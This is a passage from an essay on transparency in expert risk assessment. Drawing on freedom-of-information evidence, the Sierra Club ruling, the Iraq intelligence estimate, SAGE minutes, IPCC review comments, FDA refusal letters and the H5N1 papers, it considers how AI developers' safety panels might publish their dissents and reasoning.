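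The law firm Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* reports that Hazell's unit concluded that the quality of advice had not suffered, but that the written record was sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. An AI panel that kept records this way might judge a model just as well as before but leave the words "low confidence" out of its first draft.

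These interviews took place when the law protected officials least. A department can refuse to release policy material, and the information commissioner hears appeals against refusals. The commissioner fully upheld none of the 13 such refusals decided in 2006 and 2007, 15 of 38 in the next two years, and 63 of 86 from 2013 to 2015 (Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, 2016). If weak legal protection was enough to silence officials, the researchers had a good chance of seeing it, although habits may take longer than four years to change.

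A forced release was still very unlikely. Central government received more than 400,000 requests in the Act's first decade, and the commissioner overturned a refusal of this kind, wholly or partly, in only 90 cases. Hazell recalled that some officials were nevertheless preoccupied with one case, in which the commissioner had ordered the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The government used its veto to block that release in 2009.

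Both groups of witnesses also had reasons to slant their answers. Ministers dislike embarrassing requests and gain from saying that the law harms government. Officials are supposed to keep proper records, so those who avoid doing so have a reason not to admit it.

### Two inquiries without a measurement

The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2012) drew on 140 written submissions and 37 witnesses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information Debate* (2013). One witness, Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, said that "things are not going to be written down". He predicted that officials would find a medium the Act did not cover and that ministers' mobile phone bills would go up, Civil Service World reported.

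The Justice Committee could not conclude "with any certainty" that the Act had caused a chilling effect. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report* reprints the committee's reasoning. Hazell's research had put the effect at negligible to marginal, but distinguished former ministers and officials had raised the concern, and the committee saw no reason why they would do so if they did not believe it. That is a good reason to think they were sincere, but they could still be wrong about what caused their colleagues' behaviour. The committee itself pointed out that officials might avoid writing things down because they feared a public inquiry, which could publish their minutes whether or not the Act existed. It recommended no major cut in the public's rights.

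The government replied that the belief in a chilling effect was itself a problem and might become self-perpetuating. Officials who keep hearing that newspapers will publish their frank advice may stop writing it down, even if the law would have protected it. Staff at an AI company could do the same if their managers constantly warn them about disclosure, even if the company never publishes anything.

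The Independent Commission, which reported four years later, was expected to be less friendly to the Act. Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial?*, describe the surprise when it found the law "generally working well". The commission had received over 30,000 responses, but about 97% came through two campaigns and none came from a central government department. The volume of responses is therefore good evidence of the Act's popularity, but almost no evidence of whether officials had become less frank. The commission did hear oral evidence over two days, including from O'Donnell.

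The Independent Commission sided with the officials on timing. Under the information commissioner's guidance, the need for a "safe space" to deliberate carried little weight once the government had made its decision. The commission replied that people cannot speak freely if they know that anyone may read the discussion the next day. Few discussions will be requested, but participants cannot tell in advance which ones. The commission recommended changing the law so that a finished decision would not by itself weaken the case for secrecy.

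This argument about incentives is reasonable, but the commission supported it with logic and speeches from the original parliamentary debates, not with evidence that advice had deteriorated. The commission also worried that officials would look partisan if they had to publicly defend a policy they had privately opposed. An AI developer's employees would face a similar problem if the company published their signed dissents on the day it started selling the model.

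### Whether candid risk assessments need extra secrecy

The commission considered risk assessments separately because two of the seven ministerial vetoes on disclosure had protected them. Its main example was the risk register, in which a project team scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then combines the scores into a red, amber or green rating.

Kent County Council warned that if risk registers became routinely available, staff might keep risks "in their heads" and leave managers unprepared for serious problems. The Open Government Network, a campaign group, answered that the worst results come when officials can silently ignore a risk and the flawed register then has to be disclosed anyway, too late to help. Neither side said how many registers had changed.

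The commission decided that candid risk assessments needed no special protection. Officials should weigh the public interest case by case, and some assessments, such as those about serious risks to public health or life, deserve publication even though they are part of internal deliberations. A government assessment of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths would qualify, though its technical details might be too dangerous to release.

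Risk registers usually give only the headline risk and a possible remedy, so they resemble the conclusion of an AI assessment more than its deliberation record. They are therefore weak evidence for keeping reasoning secret. A team that has to publish only a score has a motive to lower a red rating to amber, because readers won't see the explanation. Publishing the reasons as well might make a high score easier to defend.

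### What turned up in the records

In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Worthy (2025) still sees no sign of a chilling effect among British officials. The officials he and his colleagues interviewed thought they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one, and the Act seemed to have made them take record-keeping more seriously. He is more worried about senior politicians, for whom the evidence goes beyond interviews.

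A public inquiry into a failed renewable heating subsidy in Northern Ireland found that people had kept no records of some meetings to frustrate freedom of information requests. The Covid inquiry obtained messages in which the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told colleagues that he was deleting their chat because a request could capture it. Scotland's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual" just after someone mentioned freedom of information.

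These cases prove that some people avoid or destroy records because of the law. They don't show how common this is, because inquiries usually follow scandals. People also use private channels for other reasons. In 2022, the information commissioner found that staff at the health department had used them extensively during the pandemic, but did not think they had done so to escape the Act.

As further evidence, Worthy notes that departments' use of the two exemptions for internal deliberation has not jumped. This is a weak test, because departments can claim an exemption only for documents that exist. If officials stopped writing frank advice, use of the exemptions might fall.

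The contrast between officials and politicians suggests where an AI developer should look for gaps in its records. Testers and reviewers work through documents, so the people who need a log or report would quickly notice if it were missing. Executives can decide on a release in a short call or a self-deleting chat. A company that archives its panel's papers but not the exchange in which senior managers acted on them will lose the part of the record that British experience suggests is most at risk.

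Penalties for destroying records have had little effect in Britain. The Freedom of Information Act makes it an offence to destroy information after someone has requested it, if the aim is to prevent disclosure. By March 2016 nobody had been prosecuted, although the Justice Committee noted that the commissioner's office had seen evidence of the offence. Prosecutors had six months from the act of destruction, and that time had usually run out before the complaints process finished. The offence also does not cover people who delete their messages every night, before anyone has requested them. A rule that protects the record of an AI assessment would have to apply from the day the work starts.

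Sweden has practised disclosure for much longer. Euromedia Research Group's *Practice of access to information* mentions reported cases of officials who left decisions undocumented to avoid scrutiny, but it also finds that journalists and citizens still have very good access to most kinds of government documents. Officials can also fail to register a document, so nobody knows to ask for it. Swedish archives therefore seem to have gaps rather than to be the "empty cabinets" of the old complaint.

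### How to look for a record that nobody made

Nobody can count the memos that officials chose not to write, and a thin file is hard to interpret. Officials may have been afraid to write things down, but the department may also have lost its note-takers or moved to video calls, or the meeting may have produced little worth recording. Worthy made a related point in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, that so many things had affected the quality of government decisions that freedom of information could explain only a very small part of any change.

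Researchers could still learn something by comparing the official record with a second account of the same event, such as a diary, a recovered chat or the Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts. They could also look for meetings that have no minutes. If a minister's calendar lists 200 meetings and the archive has notes of 120, a researcher can check whether the meetings without notes were more often about controversial subjects.

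Researchers could also study how disclosure affects record-keeping by looking at changes in the law's coverage. Parliament extended the British Act to academy schools in 2010, and regulations added Network Rail, which runs the railway tracks, in March 2015. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of Network Rail's senior meetings with full minutes then fell from 90% to 70%, while at a similar company outside the Act it fell from 90% to 85%. Staff cuts or new software common to both could account for five points of Network Rail's fall, and disclosure would be the likely explanation for the other 15. Researchers could collect real figures if both organisations opened their files.

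An AI developer could run an experiment to show, much better than interviews with officials can, whether expecting publication changes what reviewers notice or only what they write down. It could give several reviewers the same evaluation, containing a planted flaw, and tell a random half that their notes would be published. An outsider would then ask each reviewer in confidence what had worried them. If the reviewers who expected publication noticed the flaw as often as the others but wrote it down less often, the developer would know that its records had become less complete while the reviewers' thinking had not suffered. If they noticed it less often, the expectation of publication would have made their thinking worse.

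### The American privilege for deliberation

Exemption 5, one of nine in the US Freedom of Information Act, lets agencies withhold memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent could not obtain from the agency in a lawsuit. It therefore covers records protected by several courtroom privileges, including the deliberative-process privilege, which protects records of how an agency reached a decision.

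The privilege covers a record only if it is predecisional, meaning that it predates the agency's final decision, and deliberative, meaning that its purpose was to help the agency form a position. It generally lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice, but it does not cover the final decision or the reasons for it. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts. The protection ends after 25 years.

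The courts justify the privilege by what they call the "obvious realization" that officials will not speak candidly if their remarks may become front-page news. They cite no studies of how officials behave. The British interviews suggest that this is less obvious, at least for civil servants.

### The hidden warnings in the Sierra Club case

The US Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021) shows how the privilege applies to a written warning about risk. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule on the structures that draw in water to cool industrial equipment. These structures can kill fish and other animals, so the agency had to consult two expert wildlife services on whether the rule would jeopardise any protected species. A final "jeopardy" opinion would have forced the agency to adopt a less harmful alternative, drop the rule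 or seek a special exemption.

In December 2013, staff at both services completed drafts concluding that the rule was likely to jeopardise certain species. Their superiors did not approve the drafts or send them to the agency. Instead, they decided that "more work needed to be done" and kept talking with the agency. In March 2014 the agency sent the services a significantly different rule. The services issued a joint "no jeopardy" opinion, and the agency issued the final rule the same day.

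The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the records of the consultation. The services released thousands of documents but withheld the drafts. Two lower courts ordered them to release at least some of the drafts, reasoning that these were the services' final view on the 2013 version of the rule.

The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett wrote that a document is not final just because nothing follows it, since agencies drop some proposals. The test is whether the agency treats the document as its settled view. The Sierra Club argued that the drafts had worked like a final decision because they led the agency to change its rule. Barrett answered that only legal consequences matter, because any email might persuade an agency to change course. The club also feared that agencies would stamp "draft" on everything. She replied that courts must look at how a document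 functions, and that the privilege does not apply if an agency has hidden a final decision in a draft. The US Department of Justice tells agencies in *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* that the decision added no new factors to the existing tests.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Sotomayor, accepted that rough drafts deserve protection. But he thought a completed draft opinion, ready to go to the other agency, normally states a final view on the danger and leaves open how to avoid it. He doubted that disclosure would make staff less frank, since they already knew such drafts might become public. The services had long released them, and their regulations required that any private company whose permit was at stake be shown the draft. He would have sent the case back to determine how complete these drafts were, since one service's versions still had editing marks, while the other's may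 have lacked only a signature.

Breyer also cited an uncontradicted statement in a brief by environmental groups that the Fish and Wildlife Service carried out 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015 and issued a final jeopardy opinion in two. Some of the rest no doubt involved harmless projects. But if warnings appear mostly in drafts, and projects change before the final version, almost all the published opinions will be reassuring, whatever the experts found earlier.

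The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a government evaluator's staff write that a model can break into well-defended networks, their managers hold the draft back and speak to the developer, and the developer adds safeguards. The evaluator then concludes in its final report that the risk is acceptable. The system may have worked as it should, which is how Barrett saw the wildlife consultation, but someone who read only the final report could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problem or the evaluator had backed down. The evaluator could mostly solve this without releasing any draft by publishing a rationale that states what the staff first found and what changed afterwards.

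### Meetings in public

The Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 open-meetings law, covers agencies led by a board or commission, but not the Federal Reserve's committee. It applies only to meetings with enough members to take official action. Members can legally avoid open meetings by voting on papers that staff circulate, talking in smaller groups, or having their assistants negotiate. Bull's objection that compulsory openness pushes decisions into back channels applies directly to this kind of rule.

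Replacing meetings with written votes is easier to detect than leaving a memo unwritten, because agencies keep track of both meetings and votes. Their records would show fewer meetings and more written votes, though busier commissioners might produce the same pattern. Replacing a meeting with a round of written votes would make an AI panel's deliberation worse. The member who noticed the two-hour limit could mention it in a written comment, but the others might vote before reading it.

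### Government bodies that test AI

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the British Act covers it. The exemption for policy-making would protect some of its advice to ministers, but the Act requires decision-makers to give particular regard to the public interest in releasing the factual background to a decision. If the hypothetical panel sat inside the institute, its 9 successes in 40 attempts and the two-hour limit would look like factual background, while the dissent would look more like advice.

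Other exemptions in the Act may be a bigger obstacle to disclosure than the protection for deliberation. Separate exemptions cover national security, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence. The exemption for confidential information is absolute, which means it applies without any weighing of the public interest. The promises the institute makes to a developer when it gets access to a model could therefore determine how much the public can learn.

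Absolute exemptions can also be abused. Hazell told the Independent Commission that in countries where Cabinet papers are absolutely exempt, officials have sometimes attached other information to them to keep it secret. A developer could similarly mark a whole evaluation file as confidential when only a few pages need to be. The institute can limit this by agreeing in advance which results it may publish.

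The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act. Its internal drafts would have much the same protection as the wildlife services' drafts. The White House has already used the deliberative process privilege, among other exemptions, to withhold records about its AI testing framework.

The protection weakens once a draft leaves the government. Breyer pointed out that Exemption 5 does not cover documents an agency exchanges with an outside party, because they are no longer internal. An evaluator that sends a draft to the developer to check for mistakes, as METR does, might have to release that draft later unless another exemption applied, such as the one for confidential business information. To avoid this, officials could read their findings to the developer over the phone. The developer could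 still correct errors, but nobody would have a copy of what the evaluator had first concluded.

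## Case histories: expert risk assessments published with and without their reasoning

Readers can compare a few government risk assessments, as first published, with fuller records released later. The best known is the American estimate of Iraq's weapons, whose public version omitted the names attached to dissents in the classified version.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. Officials wrote the classified estimate in about three weeks. Three days after finishing it, they released a shorter white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), which presented its key judgements in almost the same order as the estimate.

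The US government released the classified key judgements in July 2003, four months after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them. The table sets some of them beside the white paper.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
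| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thought they were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" unnamed specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons |
| Nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for a full weapons programme inadequate | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding it; the bureau's view is missing |
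| Drones | The Air Force disagreed that their main purpose was to deliver chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" thought one was probably for biological weapons |
| Attacks on the United States | Low confidence about whether Iraq would attempt them | Biological weapons could be used "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Readers of the white paper could tell that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that the government's own nuclear experts were among them. Similarly, the Air Force was mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones. Suppose the dissenter on the invented cyber-risk panel was its only specialist in network attacks. A published verdict that mentioned "one dissent" would be accurate, but most readers would give the dissent too little weight. The developer could avoid this by describing the dissenter's expertise, although on a panel of five that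 might identify the person.

Even the classified text misleadingly attributed the nuclear explanation of the tubes to "most agencies". The four agencies that analysed intelligence of every kind were split evenly, and the majority came from two others that mainly collected intelligence. A vote count can therefore mislead readers who don't know how much each voter knows about the question.

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in 2004 and concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, thought it highly significant that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous.

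Officials said the drafters avoided "we", and so dropped "we assess" and "we judge", because nobody had settled which body would put its name to the white paper. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject rarely used "we" and still expressed doubt, in phrases such as "Iraq probably".

The white paper on Iraq's weapons left out the names of the dissenting agencies for security reasons. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the aluminum tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. The concern is reasonable in general, but the white paper already disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Withholding the Energy Department's name gave little extra protection and hid the best reason to take the dissent seriously.

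The committee found no evidence that administration officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. If that is right, much of the doubt was lost through ordinary editing. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, and the official who oversaw the estimate both told the committee that they did not know who had added the words about the US homeland. A log of changes would have shown who added them, even if the agencies had kept it secret.

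The classified text did not record all the disagreement either. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgement on drones but never joined the Air Force's footnote, and he thought the rush was probably the reason. His bureau also considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this dissent was on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. That was 60 pages after the passage it disputed, which made it easier to overlook. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* adds that some later reports dropped this dissent, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's weapons declaration.

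Even complete publication would not have exposed the largest error. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and the key judgements record no dissent on this point. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Publishing dissents can alert readers only to mistakes that someone involved in the assessment has noticed.

### SAGE and the pandemic

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers told the public that they were "following the science". Hallett (2025), a retired judge who chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic, reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that ministers used a version of the phrase at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The science came largely from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose members and minutes were secret.

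The government released SAGE's record in stages, whereas earlier practice had been to wait until an emergency was over. It published a first set of papers on 20 March, the names of participants who agreed to it on 4 May, and the minutes of every meeting so far on 29 May. After that, minutes and papers normally came out within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or national security was at stake. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had started the process that led to publication. He told the inquiry that the papers should have been public from the beginning.

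David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded to SAGE's early secrecy by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, to give its advice in public. The behavioural scientist Susan Michie told the inquiry that this secrecy was the main reason for the new group.

Secrecy also kept outside scientists from checking the work when it mattered most. John Edmunds, one of SAGE's modellers, said his subgroup had been slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Like the two-hour limit on the hypothetical panel's tests, this political doubt restricted what the experts could find but was not a scientific result. Outsiders who saw the working papers could have asked why nobody was modelling lockdowns in detail, though nobody knows whether they would have asked in time.

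Publishing SAGE's minutes let people compare its advice with government policy. On 21 September 2020, SAGE listed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among the measures to consider introducing at once, but ministers did not adopt it. The government published the minutes on 12 October, and the next day the leader of the opposition called for a circuit-breaker. Ministers now had to defend the decision as their own, although the minutes did not prove that the scientists were right.

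### What SAGE's minutes left out

SAGE's secretariat wrote its minutes as a statement of the group's consensus, without recording who said what, and the co-chairs approved them. Hallett found that the minutes excluded minority opinions that could have been significant. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who sat on the modelling subgroup, complained that reporting a single view gave policy-makers too few options. A developer whose panel kept minutes this way could truthfully say it publishes them, but readers might never learn of the dissenter's estimate of 18 to 24 successful break-ins.

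There are good arguments for a consensus statement. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, said that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask his chief advisers which one to believe. The prime minister would then rely on one person's view instead of one that many experts had tested. Reaching consensus took at most two days, according to a co-chair of the modelling subgroup. Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also described the spread of opinion to ministers in person, and officials could watch SAGE's meetings, but neither helped people who had only the minutes.

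Hallett concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have been unrealistic in a fast-moving crisis. She recommended that future minutes keep the consensus but also state how confident the group is, highlight the uncertainties more clearly and explain their causes. SAGE had done this only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have graded its confidence from the start.

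A confidence rating is easy to add, but it can't replace a written dissent. A panel that reports "moderate confidence" may have five members who are all moderately sure, or four who are certain and one who is alarmed. In the second case, the alarmed member has a specific objection that somebody should answer, and a panel with weeks to write its report has time to add a page explaining it.

Ministers also considered economic advice, which they did not publish. Hallett thought this could have given the false impression that science alone drove their decisions. An AI developer would create a similar impression if it published its safety panel's file but not the commercial arguments for the launch date.

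The four UK governments handled their own advisers' papers differently. Wales published nearly all of them from May 2020. Scotland posted short summaries from the start and full minutes from November, but almost none of its advisers' papers. Northern Ireland did not publish its group's minutes or even give them to its ministers collectively. Hallett reports no comparison of the advice the four governments received, which might have shown whether openness changes advice. The differences would have been hard to interpret anyway, because all four governments depended heavily on SAGE.

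### The people who gave the advice

Many advisers received abuse and threats. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam said people had threatened to cut his family's throats. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and told the inquiry she did not know whether she would serve again. Whitty wants governments to publish scientific advice by default but worries that naming advisers could put them at risk and drive the best ones away.

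These cases don't show how much harm came from publishing the list of SAGE's members, because Whitty and Van-Tam were already well known from televised press conferences. The effect of revealing names was easier to see when a leak at the machine-learning conference ICLR exposed anonymous reviewers.

Hallett suggested that the slogan "following the science" may have contributed to the abuse, because it implied that scientists had dictated the restrictions. She also recommended that advisers get help with personal and online security. An AI developer could reduce the risk of similar abuse by stating clearly that its executives, not its risk panel, decided to release a model.

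Hallett wants governments in future emergencies to publish technical advice and expert groups' minutes routinely and as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security and personal safety. The UK Government (2026) replied that it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but it left the government of the day to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including "public opinion". This test is much looser than national security, and a government could use it to withhold the advice that would embarrass it most.

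### The climate panel's comments and confidence ratings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes reviewers' individual objections, which SAGE's minutes left out. Outside experts and governments comment on its authors' drafts in several rounds. The drafts stay confidential until the report is finished, when the IPCC posts the drafts it sent for review, the comments and the authors' reply to each one. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments.

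This record helped explain one of the IPCC's best-known mistakes. The IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. The published comments showed that reviewers had questioned the passage and that the authors had kept it. Without these comments, outsiders could not have told whether reviewers had missed the problem or authors had ignored the warning. But the mistake did not attract wide attention until more than two years after publication, so posting tens of thousands of comments does not ensure that anyone will read the important ones.

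The IPCC also asks its authors for a "traceable account" of each important finding, an explanation in the main report of how they judged the evidence. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose a confidence level, from very low to very high. Statements in the summary cite the chapter sections that support them, so a reader can trace a rating back to the research.

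The hypothetical AI panel might write in its summary that "the model is below the threshold (limited evidence, medium agreement, low confidence)" and refer to a section on how long the tests ran. A busy reader would see at once that the verdict was weakly supported, and a specialist could find the two-hour limit on the tests within minutes.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and criticised its confidence ratings. It found that the 2007 report gave high confidence to some statements with little evidence behind them and to others too vague to refute. The council could not tell whose judgement the ratings reflected, and it urged authors to explain how they had reached them.

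The 2010 guidance addressed part of this criticism but set no fixed rule for turning evidence and agreement into a confidence rating. Two teams with the same evidence can therefore choose different ratings, and readers cannot recalculate them. A fixed formula would be easier to check, though it would leave less room for expert judgement. A traceable account is also a joint rationale, so it can leave out the fact that one author argued for a lower rating.

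The IPCC's scientists hold their discussions in private, and governments approve the summary line by line in closed sessions. In 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of a report on reducing emissions. The charts stayed in the scientists' longer report, which the IPCC released at almost the same time, so outsiders could see what the governments had cut. In the Iraq case, the public waited nine months for the text it needed to make such a comparison. If executives at an AI company insist on editing the summary of a risk report, publishing the panel's own version alongside it would limit how much they could quietly remove.

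### The FDA's refusal letters

Unlike the IPCC, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block what it assesses, by keeping a drug off the market. When it refuses an application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining the problems. *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) notes that the FDA used to treat letters about pending or withdrawn applications as generally exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Investors and patients had to rely mostly on what the company told them.

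When a company summarises a regulator's decision about its own product, it can leave out most of what the regulator wrote. In 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff studied 61 letters in which the agency had declined to approve a drug. The companies' public announcements covered only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company's announcement mentioned this.

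The FDA began publishing complete response letters in bulk in July 2025. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, reports that the first 200 or so all concerned products that the agency later approved, and that most were already public. A former FDA official called them "the lowest of the low-hanging fruit", according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Elsevier's pilot of published peer review had the same gap, because it covered only accepted papers.

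In September the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. According to the agency, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said this would help speed up treatments, inform investors and restore public trust. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* reports that he also wanted to spare other drugmakers a "guessing game".

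The FDA said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information from the letters, but leave the company's name. METR's report on four AI developers, by contrast, described practices without saying which companies followed them. A letter that names the company is more useful to investors and patients, but it also does the company more damage.

An unnamed company petitioned the FDA, arguing that companies should have more say before publication and that earlier letters had exposed confidential details, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells had also pointed out that the case for confidentiality is stronger while an application is pending. At that stage a company may still be fixing the drug's problems, and competitors could learn from them.

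The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April 2026. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL's Following Citizen's Petition* (2026) reports that investors and analysts had broadly supported the releases, which may particularly help small companies with little experience of regulators. The agency later released 14 more letters, according to Fierce Biotech. The FDA has also proposed a rule under which the existence of an application would no longer be presumed confidential.

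The complaint about redaction deserves an answer, because officials can't always tell which details a competitor would value. The agency could let a company request redactions before publication but not let it block the letter, as METR wants for its own reviews.

One part of the FDA's policy would suit AI evaluators particularly well. The agency promises that when it approves a drug, it will release every earlier refusal letter for the same application. Readers can then see what was wrong at first and ask whether the company fixed it. The final wildlife opinion in the Sierra Club case did not let readers do this. An AI evaluator could follow the FDA's example by publishing its earlier written objections to the developer along with a favourable verdict. Like the FDA's letters, these would give the institution's reasons without revealing which staff had disagreed.

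### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Case histories show how dissent gets lost. A change of style and a rule about naming agencies were enough to weaken the objections to the Iraq estimate, and SAGE's minutes were not set up to record minority views. A developer can look for the same weaknesses in its own procedures. The IPCC's replies to reviewers and the FDA's redacted letters show that institutions can publish much of their reasoning without opening their meetings to the public.

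Case histories are a poor guide to how often dissents disappear, or how often the dissenters were right. The Senate committee investigated the Iraq estimate because of a war, and people seldom look as closely at assessments that turn out well. Suppose that editors cut dissents from 50 public summaries and that the dissenters were right in 10 of those cases. If inquiries later examine 8 of the 10 but only 2 of the other 40, the dissenters will have been right in 80% of the cases examined, but only 20% of all cases. A reviewer could avoid this bias by comparing the internal and public versions of every risk report a developer writes, or of a random sample.

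A case history also cannot establish what would have happened if the record had been public. The Iraq estimate went to members of Congress and the White House, according to Business Insider's *Here's the full version of the CIA's 2002 intelligence assessment* (2015). Congress voted for war even though the classified text contained the dissents. Voters might have reacted differently to the Energy Department's objection, or they too might have trusted the majority.

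The FDA's interrupted policy might provide better evidence. Researchers could compare what companies said about refusals before September 2025, while the agency was publishing new letters, and after it stopped. If companies admitted more of the FDA's objections when they expected the letter to appear than during the pause, publication probably made them more honest. There may be too few refusals in each period for a firm answer, and the drugs will differ, but the researchers would not be choosing cases because something had gone wrong.

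## Evidence on the danger of publishing technical detail

AI developers have a stronger security argument for withholding some of their material than there was for leaving the dissenting agencies' names out of the Iraq white paper. For example, a log of a model breaking into one network could help someone break into another. If the rest of the record were as dangerous, developers would have good reason to publish only their conclusions.

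### Which parts of a record could help an attacker

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the harms that true information can cause. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, since showing that something is possible can help others achieve it. An attention hazard comes from highlighting a dangerous possibility that was already public, which leaves an attacker fewer options to search through.

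Even a bare conclusion can be dangerous. If a cyber-risk panel announced that a model could help an unskilled attacker break into a well-defended network, attackers would learn which model to try, even if the panel revealed no method. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at focusing on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

The table applies his categories to the panel's file.

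| Material | What an attacker could gain | Main hazard | Safer version to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the nine successful break-ins | Steps to copy | Data | The number of successes and how hard the tasks were |
| The 40 tasks and their scripts | Practice material and perhaps working tools | Data | The range of skills tested and one harmless sample |
| Named weaknesses in real software | A target, until somebody fixes it | Data and attention | The names, after the fix |
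| The panel's account of which attacks are most credible | A shorter search | Idea and attention | The criteria and the number of attacks considered |
| The score, the two-hour limit and the dissenter's estimate | A hint that longer attempts might work | Attention (slight) | The same text |

The account of credible attacks is the hardest part to publish safely, because the reasoning a reader would want to check would also be useful to an attacker. In other parts, the panel can remove a dangerous detail and leave the argument intact. A vetted reviewer is more useful for this account than for the score or the dissent, which anyone can read with little risk.

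Bostrom's typology also includes harms that give the public no reason to accept secrecy. An embarrassment hazard is the risk that disclosure damages somebody's reputation, which he illustrates with Meade and Stasavage's study of the Federal Reserve. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a competitor learns something valuable. A developer could truthfully say it had removed "information hazards" when it had removed only passages that made it look careless. Developers should therefore label each redaction with the kind of harm they fear and who would suffer it.

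### The bird flu papers

The best-documented dispute over publishing a conclusion without its methods concerns H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. In 2011 two research teams with US government funding reported that they had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

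The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee with no power to stop publication, to review both papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions of two studies of H5N1 avian flu without the detailed methods. Its members explained why in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The studies showed that the virus could be altered to spread between mammals, which nobody had known before. Governments could learn from the conclusion alone that they should prepare for such spread, while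 the methods could help somebody cause a pandemic. The members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

The US government was to set up secure access to the redacted details for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. *Science* agreed to the redactions on condition that the government produce a written, transparent plan for providing this access.

### The attempt to share details with vetted readers

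In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and decided that redaction was not workable in this case. Nobody had settled who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, or how to keep the details confidential once they reached laboratories around the world. The methods were also familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out much of the redacted detail.

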